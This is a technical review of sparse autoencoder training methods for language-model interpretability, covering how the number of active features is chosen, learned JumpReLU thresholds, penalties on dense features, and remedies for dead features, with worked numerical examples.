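*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) independently introduced a close equivalent of BatchTopK, called Mutual Choice. It also introduced Feature Choice, in which each feature is active on a set number of tokens per batch, those where its pre-activation is highest. Every feature therefore fires in every batch, so none can die during training. The number of tokens per feature follows a Zipf distribution, as word frequencies in English do, so a few features get many tokens and most get few. Giving every feature the same number of tokens reduced the loss recovered by more than 10%.

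Feature Choice recovered more of the language model's loss than TopK on GPT-2 small, although Ayonrinde used it only to fine-tune autoencoders already trained with Mutual Choice. It needs large batches because each feature has to fire on its quota of tokens in every batch, even if its concept is absent.

*AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) sets $k$ for each text according to the text's complexity. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of texts from 0 to 10 and trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum, to predict the rating from the language model's activation. The autoencoder converts the predicted rating into a $k$ between 20 and 320. It reconstructed activations better than seven other designs at the same sparsity on eight language models.

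This evidence is weaker than it seems. To save money, Yao and colleagues trained mainly on the last token of each of 250,000 texts, or about 15 activations for each of the 16,384 features, whereas Bussmann and colleagues used a billion activations. The seven designs also did not include JumpReLU. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns $k$ for each input along with the rest of the autoencoder, instead of using complexity ratings. Its reconstruction is competitive with strong baselines, but it requires more compute.

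The way an autoencoder selects its features may matter as much as how many it selects. Designs that keep the largest pre-activations rely on size being a good guide to importance, but Ayonrinde warns that a weak activation may sometimes matter a great deal. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) instead tests selection by the cosine of the angle between the activation and a feature's encoder row. Under BatchTopK, this left reconstruction unchanged but raised the score for detecting a known concept with a single feature from 0.667 to about 0.81. The gain was smaller under ordinary TopK, at 5 to 7 points, and a language model's explanations of the features were no more accurate than before.

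### Can L0 be wrong?

Gao and colleagues found that the best $k$ depended on what they measured. As $k$ rose, token patterns explained the features less well, but individual features became better at detecting known concepts, such as the sentiment or language of a text, and switching one off affected fewer of the model's predictions. The last two trends reversed at $k = 512$, close to the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. One interpretation is that $k$ should be chosen to suit the purpose.

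Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that an autoencoder has a correct L0, set by how many concepts are present on an average token, and that it learns the wrong features if L0 is much lower or higher. They first test this on artificial data, where the right answer is known.

The smallest example has five concepts with perpendicular directions, each present 40% of the time, so that two are present on average. The fifth concept is positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, so that any change would be due to the loss and not the starting point. The features for the other four concepts each gained a component in the fifth concept's direction. When the correlation was negative, that component was negative.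 In a language model, this could mean that a feature for French poetry contains a bit of "not Harry Potter", merely because the two rarely occur together.

A small calculation shows why training moves away from the correct dictionary. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 when present, but the autoencoder may activate only one feature per token. The first concept is present alone on 40% of tokens, both are present on another 40%, and neither is present on the remaining 20%. With the correct directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the autoencoder misses one concept whenever both are present, so the average squared error is $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$.

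Now tilt the first direction so that it mixes the two concepts in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4. The error when the first concept is alone rises from 0 to 0.308, but the error when both are present falls from 1 to 0.077. The average is

$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 \approx 0.154$$

so the mixed direction is better by the autoencoder's own measure. One can do better still by keeping (1, 0) and pointing the other direction halfway between the concepts. That brings the error to zero, but leaves no feature for the second concept by itself.

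Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for TopK autoencoders that have no biases and use the same weights in the encoder and decoder. If some tokens contain more than $k$ concepts, a small tilt away from the correct dictionary always lowers the error. Setting $k$ to the average number of concepts usually doesn't avoid this problem, because some tokens will have more than the average. A budget shared across tokens is less prone to it, and BatchTopK did recover the correct dictionary when $k$ was set to the true average.

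The proof requires only that concepts sometimes occur together, but the mixing disappeared in the five-concept experiment when the correlation was zero. The biases may explain the difference, since a decoder bias can supply the average contribution of a concept that is unrelated to the others.

### What this means for the sparsity-fidelity curve

A larger artificial dataset had 50 concepts, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture. At 18, some features were mixtures but many were correct, so setting L0 too low seems to do more damage than setting it too high. The damage from a low L0 is also harder to undo. When training began with an L0 of 20 and gradually reduced it to 11, the autoencoder learned the right features. When L0 began at 2 and rose to 11, many features were still wrong at the end.

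The strongest evidence against the usual way of comparing methods, by their sparsity-fidelity curves, comes from the autoencoder with an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Someone choosing between them by these curves would reject the correct dictionary.

The curve can still be useful. In the toy model, mixing concepts improves the training objective only when L0 is below the correct value, so this objection doesn't apply to comparisons at or above that value. Determining where published comparisons fall requires an estimate of the correct L0 for a real language model.

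### Finding a good L0

If many features each contain a bit of the same concept, their decoder directions will be more alike than they should be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over every pair of directions:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

If two otherwise perpendicular directions of length one each contain 0.3 of a shared concept, their cosine is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$ instead of 0. The absolute value makes both positive and negative mixtures count. On the artificial data, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU autoencoders trained on the same data settled near that L0 over a wide range of penalties.

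The correct L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. With only 25 features for the 50 concepts, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common concepts present at once. Even at that L0, the features still mixed concepts somewhat, because a dictionary that is too narrow also causes mixing.

For the test on language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 features at many values of L0 on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Nobody knows the true concepts in these models, so they evaluated the autoencoders on more than 100 sparse probing tasks. In each task, a simple classifier predicts a label from only a few of the autoencoder's features.

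On both models, $c_{dec}$ rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked at about the same L0. For layer 12 of Gemma, their estimate of the correct L0 is 200 to 250. Most of the open autoencoders in their survey had an L0 below 100.

Bussmann and colleagues had compared BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU at the same layer of Gemma, with 16 to 64 active features. Their dictionary was half as wide, so its correct L0 may be somewhat lower, but probably not as low as 64. If the estimate is even roughly right, they ranked the designs in a range where the autoencoder that mixes concepts best may have the lowest error.

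The estimate is rough. On layer 5 of Gemma, $c_{dec}$ is almost flat over a wide range of L0 that includes its lowest point. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend looking for the bend just before the sharp rise, and they trust the measure more for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best one. The measure also requires training a series of autoencoders. The researchers tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

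A single L0 may not suit every feature, either. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some features seemed cleaner than at 200, while others fired far too often. A single threshold, as in BatchTopK, can be too high for some features and too low for others.

A more basic doubt is whether the toy model resembles a language model closely enough. Its concepts are all straight-line directions, and its true L0 is known because the researchers set it. The probing results show that features are more useful for classification at an L0 of around 200, but they don't show that those features match the language model's own concepts. Gao and colleagues found that token patterns explained features better when fewer were active, which suggests a lower L0 is better. A person reading an activation would also much prefer 50 features to 200.

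Later work on decoder directions offers mixed support for $c_{dec}$. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that the similarity of decoder directions is the right measure of redundancy between features, because similar encoder rows may only reflect the pressure to be sparse. But *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that an autoencoder can learn a correct decoder direction while the matching feature almost never enters the top $k$. Because $c_{dec}$ ignores the encoder, it could not detect this fault. Although the paper was not a response to *Sparse but Wrong*, its result is a good reason to check when features fire as well as where their decoder directions point.

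Benchmark scores are also an imperfect check. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures at their usual settings. The probing tasks in *Sparse but Wrong* come from a different benchmark, and the main comparison used three training runs at each L0, so the audit doesn't directly undermine that result.

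## Can each feature learn its own activation threshold?

After training, a BatchTopK autoencoder applies the same threshold to every feature, even though an activation of 0.8 may be noise for one feature and a clear signal for another. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature. Google DeepMind introduced this design in July 2024, and Anthropic published its own version six months later.

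### The JumpReLU function

JumpReLU passes a pre-activation $z$ unchanged if it is above the threshold $\theta$ and otherwise returns zero:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a feature has a threshold of 0.8 and pre-activations of 0.3, 0.9 and 2.0 on three tokens. JumpReLU returns 0, 0.9 and 2.0. An ordinary ReLU with its bias lowered by 0.8 fires on the same two tokens but returns 0, 0.1 and 1.2, so the weaker activation almost disappears. A Gated autoencoder with shared weights also computes a JumpReLU, but it needs an L1 penalty and an auxiliary loss to train its gate.

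Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to penalise the number of active features directly. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of features active on the token. A feature costs $\lambda$ whether its strength is 0.9 or 2.0, so the penalty gives training no reason to shrink it.

The value of $\lambda$ determines where the threshold should be. If a feature's direction has length one and doesn't overlap with any other, and its pre-activation equals the concept's true strength, then switching the feature off adds the square of that strength to the error. This is 0.09 for a strength of 0.3 and 0.81 for a strength of 0.9. If $\lambda$ is 0.64, keeping the feature on lowers the total loss at 0.9 but raises it at 0.3. The best threshold is the square root of $\lambda$, or 0.8.

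### Training a threshold that has no gradient

Gradient-based training adjusts a parameter according to how a tiny change in it would affect the loss. A tiny change in the threshold usually doesn't change the loss. In the example, moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 leaves the three outputs the same, and the feature still fires on two tokens. The loss changes only when the threshold passes a pre-activation, and then it jumps, so its slope with respect to the threshold is zero almost everywhere. The L0 penalty has the same problem with the encoder's weights, because a small change in a pre-activation rarely changes the number of active features.

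Averaged over a large amount of text, however, the loss does change smoothly. Some tokens will have pre-activations between 0.80 and 0.81, and raising the threshold switches the feature off on those tokens. This saves $\lambda$ on each of them but makes the reconstruction worse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the slope of the average loss is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[\,I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i\,] - \lambda\big)\; p_i(\theta_i)$$

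Here $I_i$ is the increase in squared error from switching feature $i$ off, averaged over tokens exactly at the threshold, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how common such tokens are. For the isolated feature above, $I_i$ is $\theta_i^2$. At a threshold of 0.7, the bracket is $0.49 - 0.64 = -0.15$, so training raises the threshold. At 0.9, it is $0.81 - 0.64 = 0.17$, so training lowers it.

Almost no token falls exactly on the threshold, so the team estimates this slope from tokens close to it. They use a straight-through estimator, which keeps the real jump when calculating the output but substitutes another derivative when calculating the gradient. The substitute for the count of active features is

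$$-\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \quad \text{if } \lvert z - \theta \rvert < \frac{\varepsilon}{2}, \qquad 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

and the substitute for the feature's output is the same expression multiplied by $\theta$. The bandwidth $\varepsilon$ sets the width of the window. With a threshold of 0.8 and a bandwidth of 0.1, only tokens with pre-activations between 0.75 and 0.85 affect the threshold, so none of the three tokens in the example would.

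Researchers often justify straight-through estimators only by the fact that they work. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that theirs, averaged over a batch, is a standard statistical estimate of the true slope. Too narrow a bandwidth therefore makes the estimate noisy, because few tokens fall inside the window, while too wide a bandwidth biases it by including tokens far from the threshold. The team chose a bandwidth of 0.001, after scaling the activations to have a mean squared length of 1. Replacing the flat window with smoother shapes made little difference.

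In this recipe the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder weights and decoder directions learn from the reconstruction error alone, as they do in TopK. Replying to a reader of the paper's forum post, *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the researchers said they had also tried substitute gradients for the other parameters, but using them only for the thresholds worked better. Replacing the L0 penalty with L1 also gave a worse sparsity-fidelity curve.

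### Results on Gemma 2 9B

The team compared JumpReLU with Gated and TopK on Gemma 2 9B, a larger model than those in most earlier comparisons. They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens, using the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at three depths. At the same L0, JumpReLU consistently had a lower delta loss than Gated, and it did at least as well as TopK, often slightly better. It also takes less compute to train, because it doesn't need Gated's extra pass through the decoder or TopK's search for the largest pre-activations.

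JumpReLU features were about as interpretable as those from the other two designs. Five raters judged 405 features without knowing which design each came from, and gave all three designs similar ratings. The team also had Gemini Flash, a Google language model, explain 1,000 features from each of 154 autoencoders and predict their activations. JumpReLU scored slightly higher on average than Gated, but scores varied widely within each design. Gemini made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, an easier test than predicting activations on new text.

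Rajamanoharan and colleagues fairly call JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over existing methods. Their evidence comes from one language model, although they mention similar preliminary results on Pythia. Bussmann and colleagues later found that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU on the smaller Gemma 2 2B.

Like TopK, JumpReLU produces more features that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated does. These features tended to be harder to interpret, although less so in sparser autoencoders. They made up less than 0.06% of each dictionary, or fewer than 80 features. But 78 features that each fire on a tenth of tokens would add about 8 to L0, which is a substantial share when L0 is below 100. The team suggested that Gated's curve might be close to the best possible for an autoencoder without such features.

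### Anthropic's version

Anthropic kept the learned thresholds in its January 2025 recipe but changed most of the training.

| | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | $\lambda$ for each active feature | $\lambda \tanh(4 f_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2)$ for each feature |
| Parameters the penalty trains | Thresholds | All |
| Sparsity weight $\lambda$ | Rises for 10,000 steps, then stays constant | Rises from zero throughout training |
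| Scale of inputs | Mean squared length of 1 | Mean length of $\sqrt{n}$ |
| Bandwidth | 0.001 | 2 |
| Decoder directions | Length fixed at one | Length free |

Like a count, the tanh penalty is nearly the same for all but the weakest active features, but it also has a slope, so it can train the encoder and decoder directly. If a feature often fires weakly where it shouldn't, the tanh penalty can change the encoder to lower those activations, while the penalty in Google DeepMind's method can only raise the threshold. Anthropic's earlier experiment with a tanh penalty produced too many features that fired very often. The January post doesn't discuss whether learned thresholds solved that problem.

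The two teams also disagree about whether gradients should flow to all parameters. Anthropic lets them, but Google DeepMind had already tried this and found it less effective. The teams don't directly contradict each other, because their recipes differ in many other ways, and neither has published an experiment that isolates this choice.

Google DeepMind brings $\lambda$ to its final value within the first 40 million of 8 billion training tokens. Anthropic raises it linearly until the last step, so the autoencoder starts with many active features and gradually uses fewer. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments on artificial data, lowering L0 during training worked better than raising it, which gives some reason to start with many active features and reduce them.

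Part of the difference in bandwidth comes from the scale of the inputs. Anthropic scales activations so that their average length is the square root of $n$, the number of values in each one. This is meant to give the same $\lambda$ the same effect on language models of different sizes. For an activation with 3,600 values, the average length is 60, compared with about 1 in Google DeepMind's units, so a bandwidth of 0.001 there corresponds to roughly 0.06 in Anthropic's units. Anthropic's bandwidth of 2 is still more than 30 times wider. Scaling would explain the whole difference only if an activation had 4 million values. With the wider bandwidth, many more tokens contribute to each threshold's gradient, which makes it less noisy but more biased.

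The loss also includes a small penalty meant to prevent dead features. Anyone using the recipe has to choose $\lambda$ themselves, because Anthropic describes values around 10 in one place and calls 20 a reasonable default in another. The team says it hasn't tested all its choices separately, so readers can't tell from the post which changes matter.

Later in 2025, a researcher who had used both recipes reported that Anthropic's was much easier to train. In his experience, the original needed about 2 billion tokens. For roughly the first billion, L0 barely fell and increasing the penalty seemed to do nothing, so a working run could easily be mistaken for a failed one. Google DeepMind may not have noticed this slow start because it trained on 8 billion tokens. He had also never got the original to work on artificial data. With Anthropic's version, L0 responded to the penalty much as it does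 with L1, and training took far fewer tokens. The wider bandwidth is one plausible reason for the improvement, but the evidence is one user's experience and not a controlled comparison.

*Sparse but Wrong* trained JumpReLU autoencoders on artificial data with Anthropic's recipe, and they settled near the true L0 over a wide range of penalties. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty settle there even more reliably. On Gemma 2 2B, Anthropic-style JumpReLU autoencoders also seemed to detect known concepts better than BatchTopK at high L0. This may be because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each feature and can keep each one near a suitable value, while BatchTopK has to lower its single threshold for every feature to reach a high L0.

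### Controlling L0 and firing frequency

Learning the threshold normally means giving up direct control of L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues addressed this by penalising the squared difference between L0 and a target. The resulting autoencoders finished training with L0 close to the target and had about the same sparsity-fidelity curve as before.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used a version of this penalty for Google DeepMind's open autoencoders on the Gemma 3 models:

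$$\lambda\, \frac{2}{L_0^\star}\, \big(\lVert f \rVert_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

where $L_0^\star$ is the target. If the target is 100, having 110 active features costs $2\lambda$ and having 150 costs $50\lambda$. Having only 90 also costs $2\lambda$, so the penalty pushes the number up when it is too low. The team kept the original bandwidth of 0.001 and increased $\lambda$ from zero over the first 50,000 steps.

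They also added a penalty on features that fire too often, adapting an idea from *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). An L0 penalty limits the total number of firings but not how they are distributed among features. For example, two features that each fire on 10% of tokens contribute 0.2 to L0, the same as one that fires on 19% and another that fires on 1%. Because the penalty per firing is the same for frequent and rare features, training will keep a very frequent feature if it reduces the error enough.

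To discourage such features, Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each feature's frequency. If $p_i$ is the share of tokens in a batch on which feature $i$ fires, the penalty has the form

$$\lambda \sum_i \left( p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0} \right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the second term equals the first. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the two features that fire on 10% of tokens cost $0.4\lambda$ together, while the uneven pair costs about $0.56\lambda$. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens pays only a tenth more than under the ordinary penalty, but one that fires on half of all tokens pays six times as much. The researchers kept the ordinary term because squaring alone would make rare features too cheap and push all the frequencies towards the average.

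On a chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty largely removed features that fired on more than about 10% of tokens and barely changed how often other features fired. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with ordinary JumpReLU at the same L0, but compared well with TopK and Gated. This suggests that frequently firing features account for only part of JumpReLU's advantage over Gated.

The new penalty's effect on interpretability depends on how one averages the scores. A simple average across features showed no clear benefit. Smith and colleagues prefer to weight each feature by how often it fires, since a confusing feature does more harm if it fires often. In their extreme example, nearly all of a dictionary's features represent particular pairs of words, while a few uninterpretable ones do all the reconstruction, yet the simple average would be excellent. On the weighted average, the new penalty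 tended to score higher than ordinary JumpReLU, although Gated scored highest at low L0.

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether their penalty was an improvement. They hadn't tested it on practical tasks, and they worried that it might just split a frequent, uninterpretable feature into several rarer ones that were no easier to interpret. McDougall and colleagues still used an aggressive version in Gemma Scope 2, alongside the L0 target, and eliminated every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

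### Are dense features faults or real signals?

Dense features are those that fire on more than about 10% of tokens. Removing them makes sense if they are by-products of training, but not if the language model uses signals that are present in most text.

Early evidence was mixed. Gao and colleagues examined the densest features in several TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small. The two densest were the same in every autoencoder. One grew stronger towards the end of the text and fired on about 40% of tokens, and the other grew stronger towards the beginning and fired on about 35%. A language model could clearly use information about position in a text. But the ten densest features often included pairs whose decoder directions were almost exactly opposite, and the less frequent feature in each pair always seemed uninterpretable. The OpenAI team suspected a training failure in which one feature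 cancelled the other's spurious activations.

Researchers at Anthropic had often assumed that dense features were noise, but in an April 2025 note they offered plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest features in a dictionary of 30 million. Many of them tracked grammar or punctuation, such as commas, newlines or words that carry content. The team was surprised to find features this broad, because a dictionary that large has room to split them into narrower ones. However, informal interpretations of so few features are weak evidence, and these features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of MLP layers instead of reconstructing an activation.

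Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested the question more directly in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They trained an autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found its dense features, and removed those features' directions from the activations. A new autoencoder trained on what remained learned very few dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the dense features reappeared. They got the same result with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense features.

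This is good evidence that dense features come from something in the language model's activations. If training produced them regardless of the data, they should have reappeared after the removal. But the experiment can't show that the model uses these directions or that a person could understand them.

Sun and colleagues also offer a better explanation of the opposite pairs. A feature's strength can't be negative, so if a signal ranges from −3 to 3 along one direction, the autoencoder needs one feature for the positive values and another, pointing the opposite way, for the negative ones. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens had a near-opposite partner in both the encoder and the decoder. In an earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, they reported that the two features in a pair never fire together. If so, the OpenAI team's suggestion that the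 two cancel each other out can't be right. Anthropic found no such pairs among its ten features, but there is no particular reason to expect them in a transcoder, because its features represent changes to an activation rather than its contents.

In the workshop paper, autoencoders trained from different random starts learned the same space of dense directions but divided it into different features. This may also help explain why dense features are hard to interpret. If three signals are present on nearly every token, an autoencoder can reconstruct them equally well from many different combinations. Each feature may then look meaningless even though the space as a whole is meaningful.

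### What dense features represent

Sun and colleagues then identified several kinds of dense feature in Gemma 2 2B. Some track the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. In the early layers, others respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs but not to function words such as "the". Near the output, some raise or lower the probability of every token that begins with a certain letter. These letter features make up 20% of the dense features at layer 25.

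Another group of features at that layer seems to regulate how confident the model is. Their encoder rows lie largely along directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Before making a prediction, the model rescales its activation to a standard size, so a large component along one of these directions shrinks everything else. For example, suppose the part of an activation that affects the prediction has length 3, and a perpendicular part that doesn't has length 4. The total length is 5, so rescaling it to 1 shrinks the first part to 0.6. Without the perpendicular part, the first part would have length 1, and the prediction would be more confident. When the researchers removed one such direction from Gemma's activations, its predictions became more confident, and the effect was much smaller when they kept the scaling factor fixed. Not every feature in this group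 had a noticeable effect.

The most unusual group, found in the middle layers, seems to change meaning from one text to the next. In one passage, a pair of opposite features distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model's activations towards one feature or the other and used a language model to judge which one the resulting text resembled. For the pairs where steering worked best, its answer was uncertain in only 2% to 5% of cases when it was given examples of what the features had fired on earlier in the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when it was given examples from other texts. These features may act as temporary labels for whatever the model is currently writing about, although the researchers can't rule out a single abstract meaning that nobody has recognised.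 If the features are temporary labels, the usual practice of explaining a feature from examples in many different texts would fail here.

These findings make a general rule against dense features hard to defend, and Sun and colleagues criticise the frequency penalty for that reason. Rajamanoharan is an author of both papers. But they explained fewer than half of the dense features they found, almost all of their interpretations come from one language model, and they suspect that some of the unexplained features are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts. A frequency penalty penalises both these mixtures and the genuine signals. If Gemma 3 represents its position in a paragraph on every token, for example, an autoencoder with no dense features has to spread that information over many rarer ones or leave it out of the reconstruction. Sun and colleagues suggest designing autoencoders that reserve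 part of their capacity for dense signals.

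## Why do some features never activate, and what prevents it?

Researchers call a feature dead if it never fires over a long run of tokens, often 10 million. A dead feature uses memory and computation but contributes nothing to any reconstruction. In 2024, Gao and colleagues reported that only 12 million of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary were alive, and that up to 90% of the features in OpenAI's autoencoders died when the team did nothing to prevent it. The dead features also made the reconstructions substantially worse.

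### Why a silent feature stays silent

If a feature's pre-activation is −3, ReLU returns zero, and it still returns zero if the pre-activation rises to −2.99. The feature's encoder row and bias therefore get no gradient. Its decoder direction gets none either, because it is multiplied by the feature's activation, which is zero. If the feature is inactive on every token, training doesn't update its weights, so it stays inactive.

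In a TopK autoencoder, a feature can die even if its pre-activations are positive. Suppose $k = 2$ and three features have pre-activations of about 5, 4 and 3 on every token. The third is never in the top two, so it never gets a gradient. Without intervention, a dead feature can recover only if another part of the autoencoder changes, such as the features that outrank it or the shared centre point $b_{dec}$.

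The sparsity penalty is one reason some features never activate. A feature whose direction isn't yet useful reduces the reconstruction error very little, so whenever it fires, the penalty pushes its activation back towards zero. Anthropic saw signs of this in its widest dictionaries from 2023, where most features almost never fired. Neel Nanda had noticed that the encoder rows of such features all pointed in nearly the same direction, while their decoder directions looked random.

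Anthropic's explanation is that the rows had put almost all their weight on a few neurons that were only weakly active across the dataset. After the encoder subtracts its centre point, these neurons provide a nearly constant input, so weights of the opposite sign to that input act like a lower bias. Each time training pushed the features down, it strengthened these weights.

### Resampling and ghost gradients

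The first remedy was resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used in 2023. Periodically during training, it gives dead features new weights that point towards activations the autoencoder reconstructs badly. But in January 2024, Anthropic reported that more than half the features in very large autoencoders could easily be dead even with resampling.

The same bulletin introduced ghost gradients, which give dead features a training signal at every step. A feature counts as dead after 2 million tokens without firing. The method runs the dead features through the autoencoder on their own, with an exponential function in place of ReLU, and trains their combined output to match whatever the main reconstruction missed. The exponential is positive and increasing even for negative inputs (about 0.05 at −3 and 0.14 at −2), so raising a dead feature's pre-activation changes its output, and the feature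 receives a gradient.

The method also scales the dead features' combined output to half the length of the missing part. The output is then usually too small to match it, so training tends to raise the features' pre-activations until they fire normally. Finally, the method scales the extra loss to match the ordinary reconstruction loss.

Autoencoders trained with ghost gradients had very few dead features, often none, and did at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live features. The method roughly doubles training compute, but it can still take less compute than training a much wider dictionary in which over half the features die.

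A month later, Anthropic reported that ghost gradients helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. The team had also found a bug that marked every feature as dead at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from giving the extra signal to features that weren't dead. The team said it did not understand well when or why the method helped.

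By April 2024, Anthropic had stopped using both methods because less than 1% of its features were dead at the end of training. But in its 34-million-feature dictionary, about 65% were dead.

### AuxK and a matched starting point

OpenAI's auxiliary loss, AuxK, also trains dead features on the error left by the live ones. It takes the dead features with the largest pre-activations, uses them to produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of the missing part, and adds a small multiple of

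$$\lVert (x - \hat{x}) - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

to the main loss. Anthropic has described it as a variant of ghost gradients. One difference is that AuxK keeps ReLU, so it can't help a dead feature whose pre-activation is negative.

The OpenAI team combined AuxK with initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so each feature's encoder row starts as a copy of its decoder direction. The feature then starts out firing on activations that its own direction can help reconstruct. With both measures, only 7% of the features (still more than a million) were dead in the 16-million-feature autoencoder trained on GPT-4, a large improvement on 90%.

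### Anthropic's pre-activation loss

In its January 2025 recipe, Anthropic took a more direct approach and charged features for staying silent:

$$\lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - z_i)\,\lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

Here $z_i$ is the pre-activation and $\theta_i$ is the feature's threshold. (The published formula uses the feature's output instead of $z_i$, but the name "pre-act loss" implies the pre-activation.) For a feature with a threshold of 1, a pre-activation of −4 and a direction of length one, the penalty is $5\lambda_P$. Raising the pre-activation to −3 reduces the penalty to $4\lambda_P$. The upward push is equally strong at −40, whereas the slope of an exponential there is practically zero.

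The coefficient $\lambda_P$ has to be tiny, and Anthropic sets it to 0.000003. A useful feature that fires on one token in 10,000 gets the upward push on the other 9,999, so a larger coefficient would make it fire where it shouldn't. The penalty can only get a feature firing. It carries no information about what the feature should represent, which the feature can then learn from the reconstruction error.

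The recipe also uses a sample of the data to set each feature's starting bias so that the feature fires on a fraction $10{,}000/M$ of tokens, where $M$ is the dictionary's width. In a dictionary of a million features, each feature initially fires on 1% of tokens, and about 10,000 fire on each token. The rising sparsity penalty then reduces that number. Anthropic calls the pre-activation loss extremely helpful and thinks the starting bias is important, but it published no figures for either.

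### Features that are dead before training begins

These methods don't explain why some models produce far more dead features than others. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares identical TopK autoencoders trained on many models. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within ESM3, a protein model, the rate ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

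They traced the difference to numbers in the activation that are large and nearly the same on every token. Suppose one number is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A new feature with a weight of 0.01 on the large number gets a constant contribution of 10 and fires on every token, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. Only a feature whose weight on that number is very close to zero can respond to what the token contains.

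The same reasoning applies to any set of activations. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation and $w_i$ the feature's encoder row. The biases are zero at the start of training, so the pre-activation is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is a constant shift, and the second is a signal that varies between tokens. Their relative size depends on the outlier ratio, $\lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations of each activation dimension across tokens.

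### Predicting the death rate

Simon and colleagues calculate the initial death rate from the outlier ratio. Each encoder row starts as a random unit vector. Its dot product with a fixed vector of length $L$ is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $L/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of values in an activation. The shifts of different features therefore have a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{n}$. The average squared length of $x - \mu$ is the sum of the variances, $\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$, so the signal has a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{n}$.

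A feature with a negative shift survives if the signal outweighs the shift on at least one token. Over $N$ tokens, the largest signal is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the level that we expect one token in $N$ to exceed. For 100,000 tokens, $C$ is 4.26. A feature is dead by ReLU if its shift is below $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing this cut-off by the standard deviation of the shifts gives the share of features below it:

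$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\text{outlier ratio}}\right)$$

The factor $\sqrt{n}$ cancels, so the formula has the same form for models with activations of any size.

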